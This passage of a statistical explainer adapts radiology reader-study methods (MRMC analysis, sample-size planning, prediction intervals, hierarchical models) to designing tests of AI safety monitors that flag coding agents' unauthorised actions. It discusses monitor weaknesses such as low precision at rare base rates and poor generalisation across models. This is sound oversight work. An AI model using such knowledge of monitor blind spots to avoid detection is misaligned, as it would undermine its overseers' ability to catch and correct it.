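Brandon Gallas of the US Food and Drug Administration developed a method that needs no model of the AUROCs. It uses the fact that the average AUROC is a U-statistic, an average over every possible combination of one positive, one negative and one reader. The variance of such an average has an exact formula. In the notation of Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, with N₀ negatives, N₁ positives and N_R readers, it is

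σ₀²/N₀ + σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀₁²/(N₀N₁) + σ_R²/N_R + σ₀R²/(N₀N_R) + σ₁R²/(N₁N_R) + σ₀₁R²/(N₀N₁N_R).

The terms without an R in the subscript come from the cases, σ_R² comes from the readers, and the rest come from readers differing in which cases they find difficult. The variance of a difference between two methods has the same seven terms, with different values.

Gallas's formula treats positives and negatives separately, so a planner can estimate the effect of doubling the negatives without adding positives. The standard calculation with the Obuchowski–Rockette model assumes that the new study will have the same ratio of positives to negatives as the old one. But the Obuchowski–Rockette model works with any measure of accuracy, while Gallas's method requires one with an unbiased variance estimate.

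Hillis (2023), in *Relationship between Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis and Gallas methods*, proved that a version of the Obuchowski–Rockette method gives the same variance estimate as Gallas's. The two methods differ in how they calculate degrees of freedom and prevent negative variances.

When two methods are nearly identical, Cov2 and Cov3 are nearly equal, so random error makes the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 negative about half the time. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) simulated two identical methods with three readers, 25 positives and 25 negatives. Without a constraint on Cov2 − Cov3, the estimated variance of the difference between the methods was negative in about 10% of the samples. The standard Obuchowski–Rockette analysis avoids this by replacing a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero.

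### Planning a new study from Van Dyke's data

The original study didn't establish a difference, because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.0004 to 0.088, just includes zero. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* uses those data as a pilot to plan a larger study with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05.

Suppose the new study has five radiologists and 213 patients. The planner keeps σ²_TR the same and multiplies the error variance and covariances by 114/213. The variance formula then gives a standard error of 0.0164, so a true difference of 0.05 would be 3.1 standard errors from zero.

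To find the power, the planner also needs the degrees of freedom, which measure how well the study can estimate its own standard error. With few degrees of freedom, the observed difference must be more standard errors from zero to count as significant. Hillis's formula is

degrees of freedom = (J−1) × [(M + J(Cov2 − Cov3))/M]²,

where M is σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3. For five radiologists and 213 patients it gives 11.9, which puts the critical value at 2.18 standard errors and the power at 80%.

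The table shows other combinations. The program gives the number of patients for five to eight random readers and for five fixed readers, and the other numbers follow from its formulas.

| Radiologists | Patients needed if readers are random | Total readings | Patients needed if readers are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough | – | 159 |
| 4 | About 360 | About 2,900 | 138 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 | 126 |
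| 6 | 170 | 2,040 | 118 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 | 112 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 | 107 |

With a sixth radiologist, the study needs 43 fewer patients and slightly less total reading. Each radiologist added after that reduces the number of patients by a smaller amount, and the total reading increases.

For three radiologists, the program searched up to 2,000 patients without reaching 80% power. Its formulas imply that no larger number would be enough, because the power never gets much above 60%. With unlimited patients, the standard error would be only 0.0116, so a difference of 0.05 would be 4.3 standard errors from zero. But as the number of patients grows, the degrees of freedom fall towards J−1, which is two here, and the critical value rises towards 4.3 as well.

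The required numbers depend heavily on the difference the study aims to detect. *Sample size estimation*, a chapter on the same methods, describes two ways of choosing that difference from a pilot. One uses the observed difference, here 0.044. The other, a "best case", adds two standard errors, which would give 0.088. A study planned around 0.088 would be small and cheap, but it would have enough power only if the true difference were at the top of the pilot's interval. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* generally recommends starting from the smallest difference that would matter to patients, which doesn't depend on chance variation in the pilot.

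The same calculation works for showing that a new method is not much worse than an old one. The planner adds the acceptable loss to the expected gain and uses the total as the difference to detect. If a cheaper scan is truly as accurate as the standard one and hospitals would accept a loss of up to 0.05, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level with five radiologists again needs 213 patients.

### Fixed and random readers

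If the readers are a fixed factor, the conclusion covers only the radiologists who took part. Their individual differences are then part of what the study measures, so the term σ²_TR disappears from the variance. A study with five radiologists therefore needs 126 patients instead of 213.

Whether readers are treated as random or fixed changes the result on Van Dyke's original data. With random readers, the p-value is 0.052. With fixed readers, it is 0.019, and the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 0.007 to 0.080. The data give good evidence that these five radiologists were more accurate on average with spin-echo scans, but the evidence for radiologists in general falls slightly short of the usual 5% level.

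An analyst can also treat the patients as fixed and the readers as random, so that the conclusion applies to other radiologists reading the scans of the same 114 patients. This is the ordinary t-test on the five differences, which gives a p-value of 0.042. It can be useful for comparing groups of readers, such as trainees and specialists, when there are too few cases for a broader conclusion. It doesn't always reduce the number of patients needed by much. To detect a difference of 0.05 with five radiologists, the new study would still need 166 patients, because the t-test has only four degrees of freedom. The reduction is much larger with ten radiologists. For the observed difference of 0.044, *Sample size estimation* gives 163 patients if both factors are random, 133 if the readers are fixed and 53 if the patients are fixed.

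Each of these analyses is valid in itself, but it is a mistake to base a broad claim on a narrow one. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* states that published studies too often fail to specify which populations their conclusions cover.

### Five ways to divide the reading

Van Dyke's radiologists read every scan of every patient. The sample-size program can plan this design and four others:

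| Design | Who reads what | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial | Every reader reads every case with both methods | Readers and cases are both scarce |
| Readers nested in method | Every case has both scans, but each reader uses only one method | Readers know only one method, or the study compares two groups of readers |
| Cases nested in method | Every reader reads every case, but each case has only one kind of scan | Having both scans would harm the patient |
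| Cases nested in reader | Each reader has separate cases and reads them with both methods | Cases are plentiful and reading time is scarce |
| Split-plot | Readers and cases form groups, and each group is a small factorial study | A compromise between the factorial design and separate cases for each reader |

Giving each method its own readers or its own cases makes the comparison less precise, because differences in reader skill or case difficulty no longer cancel out. By Van Dyke's estimates, a study with ten radiologists for each method needs 135 patients and 2,700 readings, while the factorial design needs almost the same number of patients but only eight radiologists and 2,144 readings. Separate readers are sometimes unavoidable because no one can belong to both groups being compared. *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis for … readers-nested-in-test study designs* (Hillis and Sol, 2023), for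 example, compares 53 Australian breast radiologists with 15 from Singapore.

Using separate patients for each method can reduce precision even more. When Smith and Hillis reanalysed Van Dyke's data as if the two kinds of scan came from different patients, the standard error rose from 0.021 to 0.030 and the p-value from 0.05 to 0.15.

#### When each reader has separate cases

If each radiologist reads different patients, one radiologist's errors say nothing about another's. Cov2 and Cov3 are both zero, and the variance becomes

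(2/J) × (σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1).

Every part of the variance now falls as the number of readers grows, because each new reader brings new patients. The analysis is again a t-test on the readers' differences, but here it is valid for conclusions about both readers and patients.

The weakness of this design is that it has only J−1 degrees of freedom. By the program's formulas, five radiologists would each need to read images from about 215 patients to detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power. Each would read about as many in the factorial design, but that study would need only 213 patients in total, compared with more than 1,000 here. With eight radiologists, this design starts to save reading time. Each would read images from about 71 patients instead of 134, though the study would need nearly 570 patients in total.

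The analysis must match how cases were assigned to readers. To demonstrate the software, Smith and Hillis also reran Van Dyke's data as if each radiologist had seen different patients. The standard error fell to 0.015 and the result became significant, but only because the analysis ignored that the radiologists had read the same patients. Conversely, when readers do have separate cases, comparing their individual scores can mislead, because a radiologist who happened to get easy patients will look more skilled. Random assignment keeps this from systematically favouring any reader, but each reader needs many cases before the differences in difficulty average out.

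Tests of monitors often have this structure. Two monitors can score the same transcripts, but each coding agent produces its own transcripts, so each agent corresponds to a reader with a separate set of cases.

#### Split-plot studies

A split-plot study divides readers and cases into groups, and the readers in each group all read that group's cases. Gallas argues that this makes better use of reading time than having every reader read every case, because a twentieth opinion on the same scan adds little. If the number of readers and the number of cases per group are fixed, adding groups increases the number of distinct cases and lowers the variance.

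A split-plot design can estimate AUROC more precisely with fewer readings than a fully crossed one. In one part of VIPER, a study of two kinds of mammogram, each of four groups of five radiologists read a separate set of images. The standard error of the AUROC was 0.023, from 3,480 readings. Gallas gives 0.041 for a fully crossed study with 8,700 readings. The split-plot version covered 80 different cancers, compared with 30 in the crossed one.

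As rules of thumb, Gallas suggests that each reader judge at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases, to estimate individual performance, and that at least three readers judge each case, to estimate how much readers vary.

VIPER also tested whether results depend on the mix of cases by varying the share of cancers among the images from 11% to 50%. The ROC curves hardly changed, but as cancers became more common, the radiologists called back more women for further tests, which raised both their recall and their false-alarm rate. An MRMC analysis doesn't correct for this because its results generalize only to readers working under similar conditions.

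### Weak points

The sample sizes above were calculated as if the pilot's estimates were exact. The estimate of σ²_TR is the least reliable because it comes from only five differences, and most of their spread comes from one radiologist's difference of 0.100. Removing this radiologist lowers half the variance of the differences from 0.000551 to 0.000073. That is less than we would expect from random error alone, so the estimate of σ²_TR would almost certainly be zero.

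The number of patients needed depends heavily on σ²_TR. If σ²_TR were zero and the other estimates stayed the same, a study with five radiologists would need about 136 patients instead of 213. If σ²_TR were twice the estimate, the study would need more than 700.

In *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods*, Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum found in simulations that the estimated power is close to the true power on average, but they wrote that its variability needs further investigation. An estimate from a single pilot could therefore be far from the true power. They also stressed that the pilot must resemble the planned study in its imaging methods, case selection and reader expertise.

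Borrowing estimates from other studies is risky. One frequently used source lists variance components for 20 datasets, all from two studies. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* points out that 14 of its 20 values for σ²_TR are impossibly large, probably because the researchers forgot to divide by the number of cases, 529. Dividing gives values from 0.00013 to 0.00087. At 0.00087, five radiologists could not reach 80% power for a difference of 0.05, however many patients they read. The same source lists gaps of at most 0.014 between the correlations that correspond to Cov2 and Cov3, while the gap in Van Dyke's study was 0.131.

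The model also assumes that σ²_ε and each covariance are the same for all readers and both methods. Van Dyke's data clearly don't fit this assumption. The standard error is 0.0007 for the fourth radiologist's AUROC of 0.999 with spin-echo scans and 0.042 for the fifth's AUROC of 0.830 with cine scans. The analysis averages over these differences, so the result can be reasonable for the group even though it describes no individual reader well.

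In simulations, the test's false-positive rate stays close to its 5% target despite such simplifications. Hillis simulated studies in which two methods had the same average AUROC, so the test should find a difference in 5% of them. It found one in 6.1% to 6.4% of studies with three readers, and in 4.5% to 5.2% of those with five or ten. But the simulated ratings followed bell curves, and real readers may depart from the model in ways the simulations left out.

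No statistical method can make up for a lack of degrees of freedom. In a t-test on the readers' differences, the critical value is 4.3 standard errors with three readers, 3.2 with four, 2.8 with five and 2.4 with eight. Hillis reports that most published studies have between four and ten readers.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* advises using at least four readers, and preferably more, when the conclusion is meant to apply to other readers. Two or three are enough to calculate a result but are unlikely to represent a whole profession. With fewer than four, the paper advises treating the readers as fixed and claiming only that one method was better for those readers.

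## Sizing a test of several monitors across several models

The company now has several candidate monitors, and its coding agents run on six models. Van Dyke's study had a similar structure, with two kinds of scan, five radiologists and 114 patients. Before the company can borrow the radiology method, it has to decide which part of its test corresponds to the radiologists, and that depends on what it wants to find out.

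### Monitors as methods or as readers

If the company is choosing between two named monitors, the monitors take the place of the imaging methods. They are a fixed factor because the company will install one of them. The monitored models take the place of the radiologists. Each model provides one comparison of the monitors, and the company wants a conclusion that also holds for models it hasn't tested. A model that is easy to monitor raises both AUROCs, so its effect cancels in the difference between them, as a radiologist's general skill does, but the interaction between monitor and model remains.

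The company could instead test whether monitors in general do better when they can read the agent's reasoning. It would then compare the monitors' performance with the reasoning shown and with it hidden, and the monitors would take the place of the radiologists.

| | Van Dyke's study | Which of two monitors is better? | Does reading the reasoning help monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study compares (fixed) | Cine and spin-echo scans | Monitor A and monitor B | Reasoning shown and hidden |
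| Who takes the reader's place (random) | Radiologists | Monitored models | Monitors |
| Cases | Patients | Transcripts | Transcripts |
| Do readers share cases? | Yes | No | Yes |

As of December 2026, no published study of AI safety monitors appears to use MRMC analysis. Studies that combine MRMC with AI are medical. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), for example, uses a version of MRMC for yes-or-no judgements alongside Bayesian models of human readers. The designs below, which apply the radiologists' formulas to monitors, therefore have no precedent to be checked against.

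### Every model writes its own transcripts

Each transcript records what one agent did, so six coding agents can't share transcripts the way Van Dyke's radiologists shared patients. The cases are nested within the models, as in the radiology design where each reader has separate cases. If the models' transcripts have nothing in common, the company can calculate one AUROC per model and analyse those values with an ordinary t-interval.

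Testers usually give every model the same tasks. If a task makes the unauthorised action easy to disguise, several models will produce difficult transcripts. The AUROCs measured for those models will therefore tend to be too low or too high together, though less so than if the models had shared transcripts.

A single AUROC calculated over all the transcripts can overstate how well a monitor detects overstepping. Suppose one agent oversteps in 90% of its test runs and another in 10%, with equally many runs from each. A monitor that gives every run of the first agent the same high score and every run of the second the same low score gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC within each agent is only 0.50, because it can't tell which of that agent's runs overstep.

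Medical researchers face the same problem with patients from different hospitals. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) therefore calculates an AUROC within each group of patients and averages the results with a random-effects model. This gives more weight to more precise results but also allows for real differences between groups, so a large group can't dominate the average. The company can do the same, treating each model as a group.

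### One monitor on six models

Suppose a monitor's true AUROC averages 0.95 over all the models the company might use, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between models. That standard deviation is plausible, since Wu and Wei's probes varied by 0.019 between model families at one size and by 0.04 between sizes in one family.

The company tests six models, with 100 positives and 100 negatives from each. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the choice of transcripts gives each model's AUROC a standard error of 0.016. The measured AUROCs therefore vary around 0.95 with variance

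0.03² + 0.016² = 0.000900 + 0.000256 = 0.001156.

The average of six AUROCs has variance 0.001156/6 = 0.000193, so its standard error is 0.0139. Six AUROCs leave five degrees of freedom for estimating that error, so the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors, or about 0.036, to each side of the average.

Quadrupling the number of transcripts from each model lowers the second term of the variance to 0.000064 but leaves the first at 0.000900, so the margin shrinks only to 0.033. If the company instead tests twelve models with the original 100 positives and 100 negatives each, the margin falls to 0.022, with half as many labels as quadrupling the transcripts would require.

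| Models | Positives per model, with as many negatives | Total labels | 95% margin for the average | 95% margin for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.080 | 0.152 |
| 6 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.036 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 400 | 4,800 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| 12 | 50 | 1,200 | 0.024 | 0.070 |
| 12 | 100 | 2,400 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| 24 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Spreading 1,200 labels over 24 models instead of three cuts the margin for the average from 0.080 to 0.019. More models help by averaging out the differences between them and by adding degrees of freedom. But each model then gets only 25 positives and 25 negatives, so its own AUROC would be measured imprecisely, with a margin of about 0.06. The company may also struggle to find 24 models worth testing.

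These margins assume that each model works on different tasks. Suppose instead that all six get the same tasks, and that this gives the errors in any two models' AUROCs a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average becomes

[0.000900 + 0.000256 × (1 + 5 × 0.3)]/6 = 0.000257,

and the standard error rises from 0.0139 to 0.0160. An ordinary t-interval misses this increase. Errors that all six models share don't make their AUROCs differ, so the t-interval would use a standard error of about 0.0134. The company can avoid the problem by giving each model its own random selection of tasks. But if it also wants to know which models are hardest to monitor, shared tasks make that comparison fairer.

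The calculation for two monitors is similar. The two monitors compared earlier, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.92, scored the same 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the difference had a standard error of 0.017. Suppose that the true difference also varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.02, as it did between Van Dyke's radiologists. With six models, the standard error of the average difference is

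√[(0.02² + 0.017²)/6] = 0.011,

and the margin is 0.027. An observed difference of 0.03 would just be significant. The company can thus learn which monitor is better, on average over models, somewhat more precisely than it can learn how good either one is.

### Predicting the next model

A margin of 0.036 for the average doesn't mean that the monitor's AUROC on a seventh model will be within 0.036 of the estimate. The seventh model will differ from the average, just as the first six did. A prediction interval includes both this difference and the uncertainty about the average:

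2.57 × √(0.03² + 0.0139²) = 0.085.

Testing more models reduces only the second term under the root. Even if the company knew the average and the spread exactly, 5% of models would still lie more than 0.059 from the average.

The interval from 0.865 to 1.035 extends above 1, the highest possible AUROC, so the company should calculate it on the logit scale, as it would for a single AUROC near 1. This gives an interval of about 0.76 to 0.99. A monitor that averages 0.95 on six models could therefore have an AUROC of 0.80 on the next one.

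The company also has to estimate the spread of 0.03, which it can do by subtraction, as radiologists do for σ²_TR. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance. If the six AUROCs have a variance of 0.001156 and an average squared standard error of 0.000256, the difference is 0.0009, which gives a standard deviation of 0.03.

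Six models give only a rough estimate of this spread. With an observed variance of 0.001156, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.014 to 0.082. At the upper end, predictions for a new model would be nearly useless. The prediction interval above uses five degrees of freedom to allow for this uncertainty. This approximation can be too optimistic when the transcripts cause much of the observed variation.

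A much larger test with fewer models would give a wider margin. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested monitors on 7,500 transcripts, split equally among agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They calculated their intervals by resampling the transcripts, so the intervals apply only to those three agents. If the company tested its monitor on 7,500 transcripts from three models and wanted to generalise to other models, its margin for the average would be 0.075, twice as wide as with 1,200 transcripts from six models.

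### More monitors need no more labels

Several monitors can be tested on the same labeled transcripts, because a transcript's label doesn't depend on which monitor scores it. At 200 labels per model, testing ten monitors on six models takes 1,200 labels, the same number as testing one monitor on those models. A seventh model would add another 200, because it writes its own transcripts. Adding a language-model monitor is also inexpensive, since it can score a thousand transcripts for little money, while each additional reader in a radiology study has to be paid to read the scans.

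In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, for example, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three models each solve 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists and two language models checked the solutions and found at least one mistake in 107 of them. Eight monitors then judged every solution, giving about 1,900 verdicts for each version of the monitors' instructions. The researchers added one of the eight, Kimi K3, after analysing the others' results, and this required no new labels. Adding a fourth model to write solutions would have required 79 more.

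Yeadon and colleagues tested whether monitors find more mistakes when they know the correct answer, so the monitors take the place of the radiologists. Without the answer, the monitors' AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.90, and their balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate) averaged 0.637. That average rose to 0.796 when the researchers gave the monitors the correct answer and told them it was correct.

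Nearly all the improvement in recall came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. A monitor can catch these by comparing the solution's answer with the one it was given, without following the argument. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, recall changed by −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the monitors flagged far fewer of the faulty solutions than when they had no answer to compare.

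Yeadon and colleagues give an interval of 0.605 to 0.666 for the monitors' average balanced accuracy of 0.637. They calculated it by resampling whole questions, which correctly accounts for the three solutions to each question. They kept the eight monitors fixed, and they state that the interval does not apply to any other monitor. The monitors' balanced accuracies range from 0.525 to 0.844, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the eight were a random sample of monitors, a t-interval for the average would be much wider, from 0.54 to 0.74. The 95% prediction interval for a single new monitor would be about 0.33 to 0.94.

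Knowing the answer had a more consistent effect. For all eight monitors, recall improved more on solutions with wrong answers than on those with right answers but faulty reasoning. If the monitors were independent and either improvement was equally likely to be larger, all eight would agree, in either direction, about once in 128 tests. But they all judged the same solutions, so an unusual set of questions could have influenced all of them. Yeadon and colleagues treat the count as descriptive for a related reason: they selected the monitors themselves.

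A large panel of monitors doesn't make up for a small number of monitored models. Suppose the benefit of reading an agent's reasoning varies between monitors with a standard deviation of 0.03 in AUROC and between monitored models with one of 0.02. The choice of transcripts adds an error of 0.015 for each model, which all the monitors share. With eight monitors and three models, the average benefit has a standard error of

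√(0.03²/8 + 0.02²/3 + 0.015²/3) = 0.018.

Increasing the number of monitors from 8 to 80 would lower this to 0.015, and so would adding three models. The extra monitors would need no labels, but running all 80 may well cost more than labelling transcripts from three more models.

### Certifying many pairs at once

Suppose the company tests five monitors on eight models, which makes 40 pairs, and wants to certify miss rates below 1%. Whether it has to correct for the number of pairs depends on how it words the claim.

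If the company wants to claim that every pair has a miss rate below 1%, it needs no correction for testing 40 pairs. It can make the claim only if all 40 pass, and a pair with a miss rate of 1% or more passes at most 5% of the time, so the chance of making the claim falsely is also at most 5%. Each of the eight models needs 299 positives, which all five monitors can share, so the total is 2,392.

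A test of this claim has little power under the zero-failure rule. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes on one model 74% of the time. If all 40 monitor-model pairs had that miss rate and their results were independent, they would all pass about six times in a million. The company could instead collect 913 positives per model and allow up to four misses for each pair. Each pair would then pass 99.75% of the time, and all 40 would pass in about 90% of tests.

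If the company instead publishes a list of the pairs that passed, every bad pair is another chance for a mistake. If all 40 had a miss rate of exactly 1%, about two would pass the 299-positive test by luck, and if their results were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one mistaken pass. The Bonferroni correction, which Jawad and colleagues applied to their candidate instructions, divides the permitted error by the number of pairs. Each pair must then pass at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/40, or 99.875%, which takes

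ln(0.00125)/ln(0.99) = 665.1,

or 666 positives without a miss. For eight models, the total is 5,328. This correction works however closely the monitors' results are related, but it demands more than necessary if they mostly miss the same transcripts.

Choosing the monitor with the highest measured score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose ten monitors all have a true AUROC of 0.95 on one model, and each is measured with a standard error of 0.016. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten results will average about 0.975, which is 1.54 standard errors above the truth. If the monitors are tested on the same transcripts and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the highest result will average about 0.966.

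In Messing's general formula, the expected excess is the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of K standard normal values. In his simulation, reporting the best of ten configurations raises a developer's score by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts removes 46% of this advantage. Messing also cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score. For 27 equally good variants, the expected maximum is about 2.0 standard deviations.

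As with thresholds, the company needs new transcripts to test the monitor it has chosen. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three language models on artificial transcripts, then tested the winners on the 7,500 transcripts from real agent runs. The winners had partial AUROCs, here the average recall at false-alarm rates up to 20%, of 0.853 and 0.866, depending on which artificial dataset had been used to choose them. Further work on one winning prompt raised its score on the artificial transcripts but not on the real runs, so the artificial transcripts alone would have suggested that the monitor had improved.

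New transcripts don't remove all the bias if they come from the same models. A monitor can score highest because it happens to suit the six models in the test, and it will keep that advantage on new transcripts from them. To find out how the chosen monitor performs on other models, the company has to hold some models out when choosing it.

### Are the models a random sample?

The margins for the average and for the next model treat the six models as a random sample from a larger population. Messing instead treats models as fixed because he sees "no meaningful population to sample from". A company tests the models it can get, not a random selection, and the model it will use next year may not exist yet.

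Radiologists in reader studies are rarely a random sample either. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* applies a study's results to the populations its readers represent, and identifying those populations is a matter of judgement. But two radiologists at different hospitals are more independent than two models from one developer, which may share training data and methods.

To see how much this matters, suppose that half of the variance of 0.0009 lies between model families and half between models within a family. If the company's six models come from six families, the standard error of the average is 0.0139, as before. If they come from only two, it is

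√(0.00045/2 + 0.00045/6 + 0.000256/6) = 0.0185.

The number of families also limits the degrees of freedom. Two families leave only one degree of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The company should therefore spread its test over as many families as possible.

#### Claiming only what was tested

The most cautious option is to treat the six models as fixed and claim only an average for them. The standard error then excludes variation between models, so it falls to 0.016/√6 = 0.0065 and the margin falls to 0.013. The company would need only 42 positives and 42 negatives from each model to reach the target margin of 0.02.

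This claim is easy to defend, but it doesn't cover any new model the company adopts. It is also about an average, which can be high even if the monitor fails on one of the six models. A fixed claim is the better certificate for a company that uses a known set of models and can test each new one before relying on it. The prediction interval is still useful for deciding how urgently a new model needs testing. Its width is best treated as a minimum, because it assumes the next model resembles the earlier ones.

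#### Predicting from what is known about a model

Much of the variation between models may be predictable. Within one model family, Wu and Wei's probe errors stayed close to a line based on model size. Suppose a line fitted to the company's six models reduces the unexplained spread from 0.03 to 0.01, and the model sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The prediction margin for a new model in the middle of that size range then falls from 0.085 to 0.035.

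But the company's next model will often be larger than any it has tested. One step beyond the largest, the margin widens to 0.056, because an error in the slope has a larger effect toward the ends of the line. The calculation also assumes that the same line holds for larger models, which no amount of data on smaller models can guarantee.

#### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the scores of all the monitored models together. It assumes that the true scores come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread from the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that does this for AI evaluations, using Bayesian methods.

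The main effect is shrinkage, which moves each model's result towards the average. In the simplest version, the estimate keeps a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of the result's distance from the average, where τ is the spread between models and s is the standard error of the model's own result. For the company, τ is 0.03 and s is 0.016, so the share is 78%. If the average is 0.95 and one model scores 0.90, its estimate becomes 0.911. With only 20 positives and 20 negatives per model, the share falls to 40% and the estimate is 0.930.

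Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average. Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters when a single run of an agent can cost hundreds of dollars. But the additional information for each AI model comes from the other AI models. If the monitor fails on one of them, the adjusted estimate will understate the failure, especially when data are scarce. For a safety certificate, the company should therefore also report each model's unadjusted result.

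When there are few models, the assumed distribution, or prior, for the spread between them also strongly affects the result. One example in *HiBayES* compares only two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between models is below 0.2 on the logit scale. That would be far too narrow for a monitor, because recalls of 90% on one model and 95% on another already differ by 0.75 on that scale. The company would have to choose a wider prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating the prior openly and checking what it implies before fitting the statistical model.

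They also write that a hierarchical model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything at once. Shrinkage reduces the bias from picking the best monitor, since it moves extreme scores the most, but it doesn't ensure that a list of 40 pairs has at most a 5% chance of containing a bad one. A company that wants that guarantee still needs the 666 positives per model.

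Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a related method for NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and estimate the latter for 22 language models on three benchmarks. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. Because the method generalizes only across questions, its results apply to new questions of the same kind but may not apply to a 23rd model.

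The analysis also helps testers decide whether to add more tasks or run each task more times. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Compared with results on logic problems, results on problems about simple tables varied more from question to question but less when a model repeated the same question. If monitors show the same contrast, one set of tasks can need more tasks and another more runs of each, even when recall is equal on both.

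#### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers developed generalizability theory for exams in which both the questions and the graders vary, and Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. A first study estimates how much variance comes from each source. A second calculation, called the decision study, then uses those estimates to choose the design. MRMC planning follows the same two steps, with Van Dyke's data as the first study.

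The theory summarises a design in one number, the generalizability coefficient:

G = (variance of true differences)/(variance of true differences + error variance).

If the company wants to rank its monitors, the numerator is the variance of their true average AUROCs. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the errors are as large as in the comparison of two monitors above. That comparison gives each monitor an error variance of 0.00034 per model. With six models,

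G = 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.00034/6) = 0.88,

and the company would need eight models to reach 0.90, the target that Stanford AIMS Lab uses as an example.

This forces the company to name the population it has in mind, though it doesn't settle whether the models are a random sample from it. The estimates can also depend heavily on which judges are on the panel. Messing ran his safety test with different groups of three judges and measured how much of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. The share was 61% when the judges were three closed frontier models and 28% when they were three open ones. A company that planned its test using estimates from one group could badly misjudge how many monitors or transcripts it needed with the other.

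A high coefficient is also easier to reach when the monitors differ widely. Adding one very poor monitor raises G without making the two best easier to tell apart. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same weakness in benchmarks, where the overall coefficient can be high even when the strongest models all solve nearly every question. To choose between its two best monitors, the company needs the margin of error for the difference between them.

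## Strict thresholds and rare failures

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of positives than real work does. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains an unauthorised action. At 10,000 runs a day, the company's agents complete 3.65 million runs a year, and about 37 of these are positives.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of positives and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a year it raises about 33 true flags and 3,650 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is true. The share of flags that are true is the monitor's precision:

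precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate],

where π is the base rate, the share of all transcripts that are positive. Better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught every positive would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. For half the flags to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms in a million harmless runs.

This problem doesn't show up in a balanced test set. On 500 positives and 500 negatives, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%.

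Even at ten false flags a day, reviewers would read about 111 false flags for every real case and might stop paying attention, as Anthropic feared Claude Code's users had. A developer with 10 million runs a day would have 10,000 false flags to review daily.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false flags, but also the number of true ones. The table shows the company's yearly flags from hypothetical monitors B and C, described earlier. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but C's scores for positives are more spread out.

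| False-alarm rate | False flags a year | True flags from B | True flags from C | Precision of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 365,000 | 31 | 32 | 0.009% |
| 1% | 36,500 | 18 | 27 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 3,650 | 8 | 22 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 365 | 3 | 18 | 4.7% |
| 0.001% | 37 | 1 | 14 | 28% |

A second monitor that rechecks the flags can do better than a stricter threshold. Suppose it discards 99% of monitor C's false flags at the 0.1% threshold and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 21 true flags and 37 false ones remain. If the company instead tightened C's threshold to get the same number of false flags, 14 true ones would remain. But the company has to measure the 99% discard rate on harmless runs that monitor C flagged, and getting a thousand of those takes a million harmless runs.

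### How many negatives a strict threshold takes

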